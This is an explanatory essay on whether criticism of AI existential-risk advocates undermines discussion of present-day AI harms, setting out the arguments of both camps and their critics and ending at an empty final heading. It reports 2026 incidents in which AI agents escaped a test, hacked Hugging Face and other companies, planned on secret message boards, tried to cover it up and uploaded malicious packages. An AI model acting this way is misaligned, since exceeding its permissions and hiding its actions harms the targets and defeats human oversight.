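# Does Criticism of AI Existential-Risk Advocates Undermine Discussion of Present-Day AI Harms?

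## The two camps, their critics and the claim in dispute

People who publicly warn about artificial intelligence (AI) fall roughly into two camps. One worries about existential risk (x-risk), the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of human control over the future. The other worries about present-day harms from deployed AI systems, such as biased decisions, surveillance, fraud, lost work, unsafe chatbots and local pollution. For about a decade, some people in each camp have accused the other of worrying about the wrong problem.

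People also disagree about the accusations themselves. Critics attack those who warn of extinction, and others attack prominent AI skeptics, who argue publicly that AI's abilities or prospects are overstated. These attacks may damage public debate about present-day harms, but they may also improve it if the critics act as a check on large claims backed by a lot of money.

### Who is in which camp

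X-risk advocates, whom opponents often call "doomers", argue in public that AI extinction risk deserves priority. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are probably the best known, through their 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others work in or near the AI industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Ajeya Cotra helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's software agents escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as Futrelle reports in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026). Many advocates have ties to AI safety, the research community that formed around the problem of controlling advanced AI systems. Much of the funding for work on existential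 risk comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning.

The people who stress present-day harms tend to be closer to AI ethics, a research community that formed around fairness, accountability and harm in deployed systems. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that extinction talk is a scam and that today's AI is elaborate autocomplete. Leigh Phillips, who disagrees with them, describes their position in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) as a leading example of the "criti-hype" critique. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, coined that word in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps its sellers. The journalist Natasha Lennard makes a similar case to Bender and Hanna's in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing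 Harms of AI* (2026), where she identifies data centers and AI weapons as the neglected harms.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the camps' deepest disagreement is factual. AI safety researchers generally expect that continued development will eventually produce autonomous agents that nobody can control. AI ethics researchers mostly think this has a negligible chance of happening in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. This disagreement leads to disputes about urgency and money. The camps also differ in their values. Safety work leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics work gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Still, both communities doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same policies.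 Bristow and colleagues based this account on what people on each side have written, not on a survey, so it doesn't show how many people hold these views.

Plenty of people don't. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, broke the supposed divide into four questions that a researcher can answer separately:

- whether to study current systems or much more advanced ones;
- whether to study immediate effects or distant ones;
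- how much uncertainty to accept;
- how far to concentrate on extreme outcomes.

Someone who asks whether today's algorithms could entrench inequality for generations is studying the long-term effects of current technology, and so fits neither stereotype. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own work roughly in this category.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, is hard to place in either camp because he is skeptical of AI's abilities but worried about its dangers. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), he doubted that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had much to do with superintelligence. He also warned that criminals and terrorists could use these unreliable but widely deployed systems to do enormous damage, perhaps even to set off a nuclear war. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (September 2026), he called the end-of-the-world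 scenarios absurd and again said that many AI risks were real. David Sacks, a top adviser to President Trump on AI, belongs to neither camp and sounds relaxed about the dangers. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

The dispute between the camps predates today's chatbots. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, and in 2016 the scholar Kate Crawford called such fears "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Prunkl and Whittlestone cite both remarks, along with a 2018 paper in which Seth Baum named the factions "presentists" and "futurists". Several researchers then proposed ways to reconcile the two sides. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), for instance, argued that near-term problems affect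 how vulnerable society will be to later dangers. In 2023 two open letters brought the dispute to a wide audience. One called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the other, a single sentence, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Marcus signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement, and told reporters that society should look to where the real dangers lie, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

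### Three kinds of critic

People criticize x-risk advocates for at least three reasons. Present-harms critics, for example, want attention, money and laws directed at damage that is already happening. Lennard calls talk of existential risk a "highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", and finds it suspicious that technology executives raised the alarm just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing.

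Capability skeptics, such as Marcus, think the warnings rest on mistaken beliefs about what AI can do or what it would take to kill everyone. Bender and Hanna are capability skeptics as well as present-harms critics. This overlap is common, and is one reason outsiders confuse the two positions.

Opponents of regulation fear what the warnings will lead governments to do. Sacks would leave it to developers to make their technology safe.

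The three kinds of critic often use the same words. On social media, the socialist writer Richard Seymour called AI risk a "PR game". He expanded on the charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who predict extinction are advertising the importance of their own work and that the fantasy distracts from real damage. A few days earlier, Stauffer (2026) had asked nearly the same question on a conservative website in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, which tied the warnings to a push for new regulations. A reader therefore cannot tell from the charge alone whether a critic wants more regulation or less.

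The charge of regulatory capture is just as ambiguous. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. Bristow and colleagues list two versions of the complaint. In one, x-risk talk helps large companies obtain burdensome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. In the other, it lets companies appear to welcome regulation while they escape rules on the ordinary systems they already sell. An opponent of regulation can conclude from the first version that governments should do nothing, while a present-harms critic sees the second as a reason to regulate ordinary systems now.

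If attacks on existential-risk advocates damaged the discussion of present-day harms, they would defeat the purpose of critics who want to address those harms, but not of critics who oppose all AI regulation.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about the critics tend to slide between these claims:

1. Talk of existential risk reduces attention to present-day harms. This is the distraction hypothesis.
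2. Attacks on x-risk advocates damage discussion of present-day harms.
3. Attacks on AI skeptics damage discussion of present-day harms.

The distraction hypothesis has the most defenders, though some of them hold a weaker or different view. In a comment on the pause letter, which Techdirt quoted, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called long-term concerns valid but said that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) also grants that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but puts present harms first because researchers have limited resources. One can accept that ranking without believing that x-risk talk has taken anything away from work on present harms. Marcus makes a different complaint about "Doomer" talk, arguing that each new alarm brings AI companies more investment and so more power.

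The claim about attacks on x-risk advocates has fewer explicit defenders. Phillips comes close to defending it in Jacobin, urging the left to confront AI's dangers through unions and state regulation without demonizing whistleblowers as "tech bros". Bristow and colleagues warn more generally that an us-against-them fight between the two camps could draw AI into partisan politics and deadlock regulation, which would benefit nobody. They support this by analogy with climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic, where polarization weakened the public response. The analogy is reasonable, but they did not measure any such effect in AI.

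Attacks on skeptics are easy to find. Futrelle's title calls them "AI risk deniers", and Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* accuses the left as a movement of refusing to engage seriously with the technology. Such attacks could directly undermine discussion of present-day harms, because some of these skeptics are also leading voices on those harms. A reader who dismisses Bender on what language models can do may also stop listening to her on surveillance. Any damage to that discussion from attacks on Yudkowsky or Hubinger would be less direct.

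Refuting the distraction hypothesis would not settle whether criticism of x-risk advocates undermines discussion of present-day harms, as an invented case shows. Suppose a newspaper prints ten articles a month on biased hiring software, scams and similar harms. Extinction warnings become big news, the editors add pages to cover them, and the count stays at ten, so the distraction hypothesis is false at this newspaper. Then a columnist starts calling the people behind the warnings frauds. The count might drop to seven, because the quarrel fills the space or because readers tire of everyone who complains about AI. It might also rise to thirteen, because the columnist ends each attack with a harm that no one had reported. We can't predict which will happen from the earlier result. It shows only that one popular reason for attacking x-risk advocates was a bad reason in this case, which doesn't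 mean that the attacks do any damage.

Rejecting the distraction hypothesis is in some tension with believing that the attacks do harm. People who reject it because they think attention is not a fixed quantity will find it hard to argue that feuds about "doomers" take attention away from biased software. They would have to point to another mechanism, such as lost trust or allies.

### What the critics are attacking

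"Attack" covers very different kinds of criticism. Some critics attack an argument. Marcus, for example, says that even a superintelligent machine with a motive to kill would need some way to annihilate the whole species, and that no advocate has explained this step well. This is usually the most respectable kind of criticism, but the critic can still get the argument wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for existential risk with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone use the exchange to show how the idea of two opposed camps leads people to misread each other.

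Criticism of evidence is narrower. Bender and Hanna wrote in Scientific American that "AI doomers" cite "junk science". They were referring to a Microsoft Research preprint that reported signs of general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4, and to OpenAI's own technical reports. Outsiders could not test the claims in OpenAI's reports because the company would not describe its training data. That objection can be checked, and more openness from OpenAI would answer it.

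Other criticisms concern funding and motive. They include Seymour's "sales pitch" charge and Sacks's suggestion, reported by Hallas in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026), that someone "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who left in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction. Lennard is more careful, and sets aside what the executives really believe and asks whom their warnings serve.

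Attacks on character have the least to do with the argument. Marcus was hostile to "Doomers" but, in the same post, defended Coxon against people who had spread falsehoods about Coxon's career and who had called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence.

An ad hominem attack goes after a speaker's character, motives or connections instead of the speaker's argument. When Hubinger gives a figure of more than 10 percent, most of the public can't check it and must decide how far to trust him, so questions about expertise and financial interest are fair. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, contends that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. He may be wrong, but his claim bears on how much weight their testimony deserves. Marcus argues more narrowly that Coxon could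 speak with authority about what employees of AI companies believe, but with much less about how the wider world works. Neither point would count against an argument that a reader can follow and test without trusting the person who makes it.

### What "undermine" could mean

The claim that attacks on x-risk advocates undermine discussion of present-day harms is too vague to test until someone specifies what would decline. It could be public concern, in which case people would worry less about biased decisions or lost work after reading an attack on an x-risk advocate. Researchers could also count news articles and online searches about those harms, or track the grants that fund work on them. In legislatures, bills on deployed systems might fail or lose their main provisions. Trust might also fall in everyone who warns about AI, including people who have never mentioned extinction.

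These measures can move in opposite directions. A public feud is newsworthy, so it could increase coverage of AI's harms while lowering trust in the people who describe them. Concern could rise while legislation stalls. The kind of attack also matters, since an experiment on insults would reveal little about the effect of a careful critique of evidence. Each measure must be compared with what would have happened without the attacks. That comparison is hard to make for events such as those of September 2026, when rogue agents, a resignation, executives' warnings and the attacks on them all made news within weeks.

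A loss of trust is especially hard to attribute to one cause. Phillips invokes the boy who cried wolf, whose false alarms left people less likely to respond when a real wolf came. If the public loses faith in everyone who warns about AI, the cause may be the critics who mocked the warnings or earlier warnings that did not come true. A poll that recorded only falling trust could not distinguish between these causes.

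## The arguments for and against attacking existential-risk advocates

Arguments against attacking existential-risk advocates are scattered through essays that are mostly about whether AI is dangerous. The advocates' critics have defended themselves at greater length. Writing each argument out as premises and a conclusion makes its weak step easier to find.

### How the attacks could do damage

The most practical argument is about alliances:

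1. Both camps want governments to restrain the same few companies, and some rules would serve both.
2. Passing such rules against rich opponents takes a broad alliance.
3. People who accuse each other of fraud rarely form alliances.
4. Therefore, attacks on x-risk advocates make it harder to pass rules that would also reduce present-day harms.

The two camps share some ground. Phillips reports in Jacobin that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced research until the United States has a strict safety regime. Present-harms critics who want to slow AI companies down could support it for their own reasons. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why private companies have so much power over the future, whether or not AI causes extinction,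 and either camp could put that question to legislators. Even some opponents of extinction talk regret the split. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues called it odd that two communities with the same basic aim had fallen out, and noted that leaders in AI ethics had not signed either of that year's open letters.

But the argument applies only to rules that both camps want. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on the open release of AI models might help prevent a rogue AI while hindering efforts to make AI transparent or prevent monopolies. A present-harms critic who kept quiet for the sake of the alliance would lose that dispute by default. Disagreement needn't end an alliance, since two groups can support one bill while disagreeing about the next. Accusations of fraud are more likely to end it, so the argument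 counts mainly against attacks on character and motive.

Another worry is that "it is all hype" helps the wrong people:

1. If AI is mostly hype, governments have little reason to regulate any of it, including chatbots and hiring software.
2. Opponents of regulation have the money and the motive to repeat this.
3. Therefore, critics who say it help to leave present-day harms unregulated.

Johnston (2026) writes in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that after Coxon's resignation, industry insiders and political groups spread the story that AI safety is a "psyop", perhaps one run for big technology companies, and used it to argue against regulation. The story gained ground with several politicians and in the White House. Johnston grants that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI and that they deserve skepticism too.

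Johnston's evidence is about who spread the story, but they may not have learned it from present-harms critics. Critics can also make the point in a way that doesn't help opponents of regulation. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that exaggerating AI's abilities leads people to use it in war and medicine before it is ready. Marcetic's main example, from CNN, is an American military analyst who used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot invented components for a nuclear weapons program, and military planes had taken off to support a raid on the ship before officials discovered the mistake. Readers who accept this argument will probably want more rules. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker also separates AI safety from AI doom, so readers can reject predictions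 of extinction and still want safe systems.

Phillips and Futrelle are more concerned that the attacks will teach people to ignore true warnings:

1. Some warnings about AI are true.
2. People who have learned to treat such warnings as a sales technique stop checking them.
3. Therefore, blanket attacks on those who warn make it less likely that anyone will act on the true warnings.

In Jacobin, Phillips admits that the suspicion of hype is understandable. Earlier fears that overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug or microscopic black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would end the world proved wrong, and Silicon Valley had recently oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse. But the evidence still needs to be examined, even if the story about hype is plausible, and Futrelle cites several incidents. During the summer of 2026, a swarm of about 1,200 OpenAI agents used secret message boards they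 had built to plan the Hugging Face hack and the attempt to cover it up. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed one case. Researchers also found that OpenAI agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a widely used store of software code, and tried to steal credentials there. OpenAI called those actions benign.

These break-ins were present-day harms, and a reader who had dismissed all talk of rogue AI as science fiction might have ignored them. But raising false alarms probably causes more disbelief than pointing out that they are false, and a critic who checks each warning can make the true ones more credible. Phillips's argument is therefore strong against Seymour's claim on social media that AI risk is "100 percent bullshit", but weak against a critic who disputes a particular step in a particular scenario.

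Some people defend extinction warnings by arguing that worries about different AI dangers reinforce each other. A new reason to fear a technology seldom makes people less afraid of the dangers they already knew about. After a plane crash caused by pilot error, for instance, editors may well want more stories about poor maintenance. Interest in AI's dangers could grow in the same way, drawing attention from unrelated subjects, and survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi are consistent with this. If concern does spread this way, ridiculing one danger may reduce concern about the others.

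That last step is a guess, because evidence that warnings reinforce each other does not show what happens when someone attacks one of them. A critic who dismisses the risk of extinction but calls biased software a real problem may redirect concern without reducing it.

A more cynical argument holds that the complaint "X distracts from Y" is often about group status. Hardly anyone complains that talk of hospital funding distracts from climate change, although both compete for time and money. The complaint seems natural when the two causes have rival advocates. Taking extinction risk seriously means admitting that Yudkowsky and others were right about something important, which makes people more likely to believe them on other subjects and less likely to believe their opponents. If this motive drives the attacks, they determine who counts as an expert but do little for people harmed by biased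 AI systems.

Some critics say openly that they are fighting about standing. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the warnings should be answered by challenging their framing, not their probabilities, because the industry has set the terms of debate. He cites Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The dispute is reasonable, since the experts whom journalists call strongly influence which harms the public hears about. The philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that a 2023 editorial in Nature made a similar complaint about technology executives crowding out other voices. But the theory about group standing is also a theory about the critics' motives, so anyone who rejects the "sales pitch" charge as ad hominem should be equally wary of it.

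### Finite attention

Richards and colleagues offer the fullest version of the case that extinction talk does harm. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can consider only so many problems, and funders pay for what society ranks highest.
2. Making AI extinction a global priority would take some of this attention and money from other problems, including known harms of AI.
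3. Extinction by a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely.
4. Therefore, AI extinction should not be a global priority, and raising public alarm about it is likely to do harm.

They compare the danger to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but receives little government spending because it is improbable. They do not want research on extinction to stop, and they accept that the subject draws policymakers' attention to AI safety. Their most distinctive claim is that giving priority to existential risk can hinder work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". For example, teaching people to resist manipulation by today's chatbots would also help if a much more capable system tried to manipulate them.

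Much of this debate depends on whether extinction is very unlikely. Richards and colleagues defend that claim by listing checkpoints at which people could intervene. They argue that AI systems depend on humans for metals, power plants, chips and cables, so a machine would need a fully automated economy before it could do without us, and we would notice one being built. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has likewise argued that people will see the danger coming and have time to change course, according to Schneier on Security (2023). Swoboda and colleagues accept that people can intervene before anyone builds a superintelligence, but they are much less hopeful about intervening afterwards, because a system better than humans at planning and persuasion could find ways around its dependence on us. If they are right, moving attention to extinction could be justified even though attention is finite.

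Swoboda and colleagues also test the distraction argument. They reconstruct it as claiming that talk of existential risk has four effects, and that anything with those effects distracts from present-day harms. If both claims are true, it follows that talk of existential risk distracts from present-day harms. They then ask whether each effect happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

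| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Does x-risk talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. | They find no evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. | Not necessarily. Money could also go to present-day problems. |
| Executives dominate policy debates and promote self-regulation | Partly. Academics, politicians and civil society groups speak up too. | Probably not. Executives have long dominated such debates in other industries. | It could. |
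| Companies steer public debate towards the future | There is limited evidence that they do. | Probably not. OpenAI allegedly used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting risks. | Somewhat, if companies also played down current harms. |
| Politicians write laws for future AI | Mostly not. California passed laws on deepfakes in 2024. | Probably not. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk that year. | In principle. |

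Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported but concede some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias out of training data might greatly help people whom an algorithm treats unfairly but do little to prevent extinction.

Their analysis exposes missing causal steps well, but some of their evidence is thin. They point out that attention to present-day harms held steady or grew after extinction became a popular subject, but it might have grown faster otherwise. A few California laws and one executive order aren't enough to show what legislators would have done without the warnings about extinction. Phillips mentions a case that fits the finite-attention model better. The UK government's AI Security Institute moved from evaluating ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. He cites this to show that people outside the industry are worried,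 but a present-harms critic could cite it as an example of displacement. The example is mixed, because cyberattacks are also present-day harms.

People on both sides of this dispute have jobs that a hostile reader could use against them. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's coauthors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the finite-attention essay, is a vice president at Google. Neither job matters much here, since readers can follow both arguments for themselves.

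If attention is as scarce as Richards and colleagues believe, attacks on x-risk advocates use it up too. A column about whether Hubinger is sincere takes as much space as a column about extinction, and neither covers insurance companies' use of AI to deny claims. The finite-attention model therefore supports writing about present-day harms directly, and supports criticizing x-risk advocates only if the criticism draws more attention to those harms than it takes away.

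Müller and Spielkamp wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that investigates automated systems. Their version of the distraction argument criticizes a method of setting priorities and does not depend on limited news coverage. Many effective altruists compare actions by expected value, which is the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and a trillion people could live in the future. Its expected benefit is a million lives, which few projects against biased software could match. Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on near-term and long-term problems could in theory be complementary. They think cooperation fails when one side's calculations always rank the other's concerns lower and leave no place for rights that nobody may trade away.

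Many warnings don't depend on the trillion future people, however. If Hubinger is right that AI has more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, the expected toll among people alive today is over 800 million. The argument is then about whether the 10 percent is right, which is a factual question. Müller and Spielkamp would answer that such figures are personal judgments presented as measurements, since nobody can observe repeated trials of human extinction. That is a fair objection to the figure, but it doesn't show that the true probability is small. It also doesn't apply to x-risk advocates who set priorities without such figures.

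### Criti-hype and the companies' interests

The criti-hype argument concerns who benefits from the warnings. Vinsel's point was that such criticism "both feeds and feeds on hype", as Seymour recalls in Jacobin. The historian David C. Brock had a similar idea in mind with the phrase "wishful worries", meaning "problems that it would be nice to have". Bender and Hanna made the charge at book length in *The AI Con*. If a chatbot is only elaborate autocomplete, as they believe, the warnings credit it with powers it doesn't have. Seymour and Lennard revived the argument in September 2026:

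1. A warning that a product could wipe out humanity implies that the product is immensely powerful.
2. Investors, customers and governments pay for powerful technology.
3. Therefore, the warnings help AI companies, whatever the speakers intend.

Seymour does not accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying. He argues that fear of AI gives people a reason to build it, because they believe less careful people will build it if they don't. Such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Lennard adds that the same people are likely to profit from both the AI boom and investment in AI safety.

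The second premise is weaker than it looks. Lennard herself notes that AI stocks had fallen in the days around the executives' warnings. A few days of trading prove little, but a sales pitch would be expected to raise share prices. Phillips objects that many people who want stronger precautions are independent academics, whistleblowers or public officials. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, for example, sees AI as a danger to the banking system. Even if the warnings do help the companies, they could still be true, just as a flood warning can be accurate even though it benefits firms that build flood defenses.

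Seymour also argues that the warnings are false. A language model, he writes, has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Researchers may find it convenient to describe its behavior as goal-seeking, but he thinks theorists are wrong to treat this description as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation. This criticizes an argument, so x-risk advocates can answer it on its merits. They might reply that the danger lies in what a system does. As Futrelle observes, AI agents can't feel excitement but can act as though they do, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face did damage whether or not they had goals in Seymour's sense.

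Marcus makes a bolder causal claim than Seymour or Lennard. He thinks ten years of "Doomer" talk have made the world more dangerous, because the investment it attracted has concentrated power in a few companies. He also complains that x-risk advocates have raised perhaps a billion dollars without demonstrating a working solution to the central problem of controlling advanced AI.

Marcus doesn't compare investment with and without the warnings, and as Swoboda and colleagues suggest, the success of ChatGPT alone could explain the investment. The history of OpenAI supports his claim better than the behavior of investors does. If worried people founded a leading AI company partly because they were worried, their ideas contributed to the race even if the warnings excited no investors. We don't know how much difference this made, since DeepMind was already working on advanced AI with Google's money.

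Some critics fear that a focus on superintelligence leads to regulatory capture, with rules that suit the industry. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of promoting the idea of superintelligence to get such rules when governments began to discuss regulation after ChatGPT's release. Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a comfortable risk for a business to discuss, because profits continue if AI stays under control and nobody is left to care about them if it doesn't.

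Companies do not usually emphasize the dangers of their own products. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives typically played them down. Rules about catastrophic risk can also be expensive for AI companies, and California's governor cited this burden as a reason for his 2024 veto. The capture argument needs to be checked against the text of each proposed rule, since some would cost the largest companies a lot and others almost nothing.

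### Alexander's reply to the corporate-plot theories

Some critics go further and say that the companies planned the warnings. The blogger Scott Alexander describes three such theories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). In one, companies advertise their products by saying how dangerous they are. In another, they fill the news with talk of extinction to leave less room for stories about plagiarism and water use. In the third and most popular, they want governments to trust a few big companies with AI and ban everyone else. Alexander calls all three clearly false.

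His first reason is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award with Yann LeCun, have both become prominent for warning about AI. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. Hinton is a less convincing outsider than Bengio because he worked at Google until 2023. But other people were willing to lose money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company.

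Alexander's second reason is that company leaders were worried before they had companies. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, debated the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in 2013, two years before OpenAI existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke publicly about the fear that competing developers would neglect safety. Alexander's third reason is that the supposed plots would be stupid. Swoboda and colleagues similarly note that a company that frightens the public risks more regulation of the products it already sells.

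This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the danger to sell software. It is weaker against critics who are talking about effects. Lennard sets the executives' beliefs aside, so proof of their sincerity doesn't rebut her argument. Seymour already accepts that the insiders are sincere. Alexander's history even supports Seymour's argument, because Amodei feared a race in 2017 and later founded one of the companies that Coxon accuses of racing. The evidence doesn't refute Marcus's claim about enriching the companies either, though that claim still lacks evidence.

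A weaker form of the regulatory capture charge remains plausible, because people can honestly favor rules that suit their employers. According to a New Yorker report that Alexander quotes, an adviser Amodei had hired proposed in 2017 that AI labs form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. The proposal looks like a sincere attempt to prevent an arms race, but it could also have given established labs unusual influence over the rules for everyone else.

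The survey weakens Ball's argument that working in the industry makes people less reliable, because it suggests that people outside the companies are worried too. But those people are still AI researchers. Ball and Marcus both doubt that building AI teaches anyone how a species might go extinct, and finding more worried AI researchers would not remove that doubt.

### Attacks on AI skeptics

Skeptics face attacks that resemble the ones they make. In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into those who think that it "is fake and sucks" and those who think that it is "real and dangerous". Newton joined the second group in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, and used Marcus as the chief representative of skepticism. The essay's argument bears directly on present-day harms:

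1. Some present-day harms happen because AI works well.
2. People who insist that AI doesn't work are unlikely to look for those harms.
3. Therefore, skeptics who deny AI's abilities understate present-day harms, and criticizing them improves the discussion.

Newton's example was cyberattacks. Amazon's chief security officer said the number of attempted attacks the company saw each day had risen from about 100 million to 750 million within six or seven months, and linked the rise to generative AI. The figure does not show how many attempts involved AI, so the break-ins of 2026 are a better example. Newton accused skeptics of focusing on what AI did badly while its developers extended what it could do. For instance, Marcus had publicized simple problems that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 later got them right. Marcus replied that newer models often learn the published examples but still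 fail on slight variations.

Skeptics who deny what AI can do may also lose their audience. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) warned on a blog that calling AI useless destroys a critic's credibility with everyone who has found it useful, and so damages criticism of AI in general. Someone who uses a chatbot at work every day may reasonably doubt the critic's other claims.

Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, replied that Newton had set up a false choice, because a weak AI system can still be dangerous. A system with no grasp of facts can produce propaganda, and an army can use one that makes things up to choose targets. Marcus listed harms that Newton had scarcely mentioned, including scams, denied insurance claims, covert racism and false memories planted by AI. He also agreed with Newton about a good deal. He expected progress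 in language models to slow, but thought that even a 5 percent chance of being wrong was enough reason to prepare immediately for much more dangerous AI. Models have improved a great deal since then, which supports Newton's warning about judging AI by its current failures.

Newton and Marcus were partly describing different kinds of harm. The invented cargo on the Chinese ship was dangerous because the chatbot failed, while the hacks of 2026 were dangerous because the agents succeeded. Fraud can involve both, since a convincing fake voice is a success for the scammer and a chatbot that gives false financial advice is a failure for its user. Skeptics are good at finding harmful failures, but those who deny AI's abilities will tend to miss the harms that come from success, while enthusiasts will tend to miss the failures.

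Newton's argument does not apply to most of the people called skeptics. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Benjamin Riley (2024) thought Newton had misunderstood who the skeptics were and what they believed. According to Willison (2024), Riley proposed at least nine groups in place of Newton's two. Willison appears among the "Technical AI Skeptics", who want to understand what AI can do as well as where it fails. *The AI Skeptics* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, distinguishes people who think AI is a con, people who think language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, and people who regard AI as a powerful but normal technology that institutions will adopt slowly. Only the first group's view is close to "fake and sucks".

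Newton conceded that Marcus did not quite hold that view either, but said that Marcus's arguments were "extremely useful" to people who did. Marcus compared this to blaming Taylor Swift because some murderers enjoy her music. Both sides argue this way when it suits them. Seymour and Lennard say that x-risk advocates are useful to AI companies, and people worried about the "all hype" line say that critics are useful to opponents of regulation. Being useful to the wrong people is a reason to speak carefully, but it doesn't show that a claim is false, and treating it as a reason not to speak would silence almost everyone.

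Disconnect makes the opposite case, that attacks on skeptics do the damage:

1. Technology companies have large publicity budgets, and many journalists repeat what they say.
2. Skeptics check those claims and publicize the failures.
3. Therefore, journalists who teach the public to ignore skeptics leave companies with less scrutiny and the public with more harm.

Its examples come from earlier technologies. Newton said in January 2024 that he deeply regretted keeping an open mind about cryptocurrency, because much of what he had covered lost people money. The journalist Sam Harnett found that reporters in the 2010s adopted companies' phrases, such as "sharing economy", and helped firms like Uber avoid scrutiny while workers lost protections. These cases show why skeptics are useful, but skepticism about cryptocurrency is not evidence of whether a particular AI system works. In *Ed Zitron's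 AI prediction track record*, Luu suggests that people who call something impossible while it is already happening are probably wrong. Luu has also seen many skeptics dismiss anyone who disagrees with them as a self-interested liar. Skeptics who do this are refusing the kind of scrutiny that Disconnect values them for providing.

The exchange soon became personal. Newton published a rejoinder that defended the original framing and accused skeptics of intellectual dishonesty. Marcus, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, accused Newton of the same, called him a "fan boy" and quoted other writers who had found the essay lazy or thought it attacked a straw man. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, argued more moderately that AI is real and the hype around it is manufactured.

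Neither of Marcus's replies addressed the cyberattacks, Newton's main example of a present-day harm. But Newton's criticism also prompted Marcus to list for his readers other harms that Newton's essay had left out.

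## Experiments on risk messages and on personal attacks

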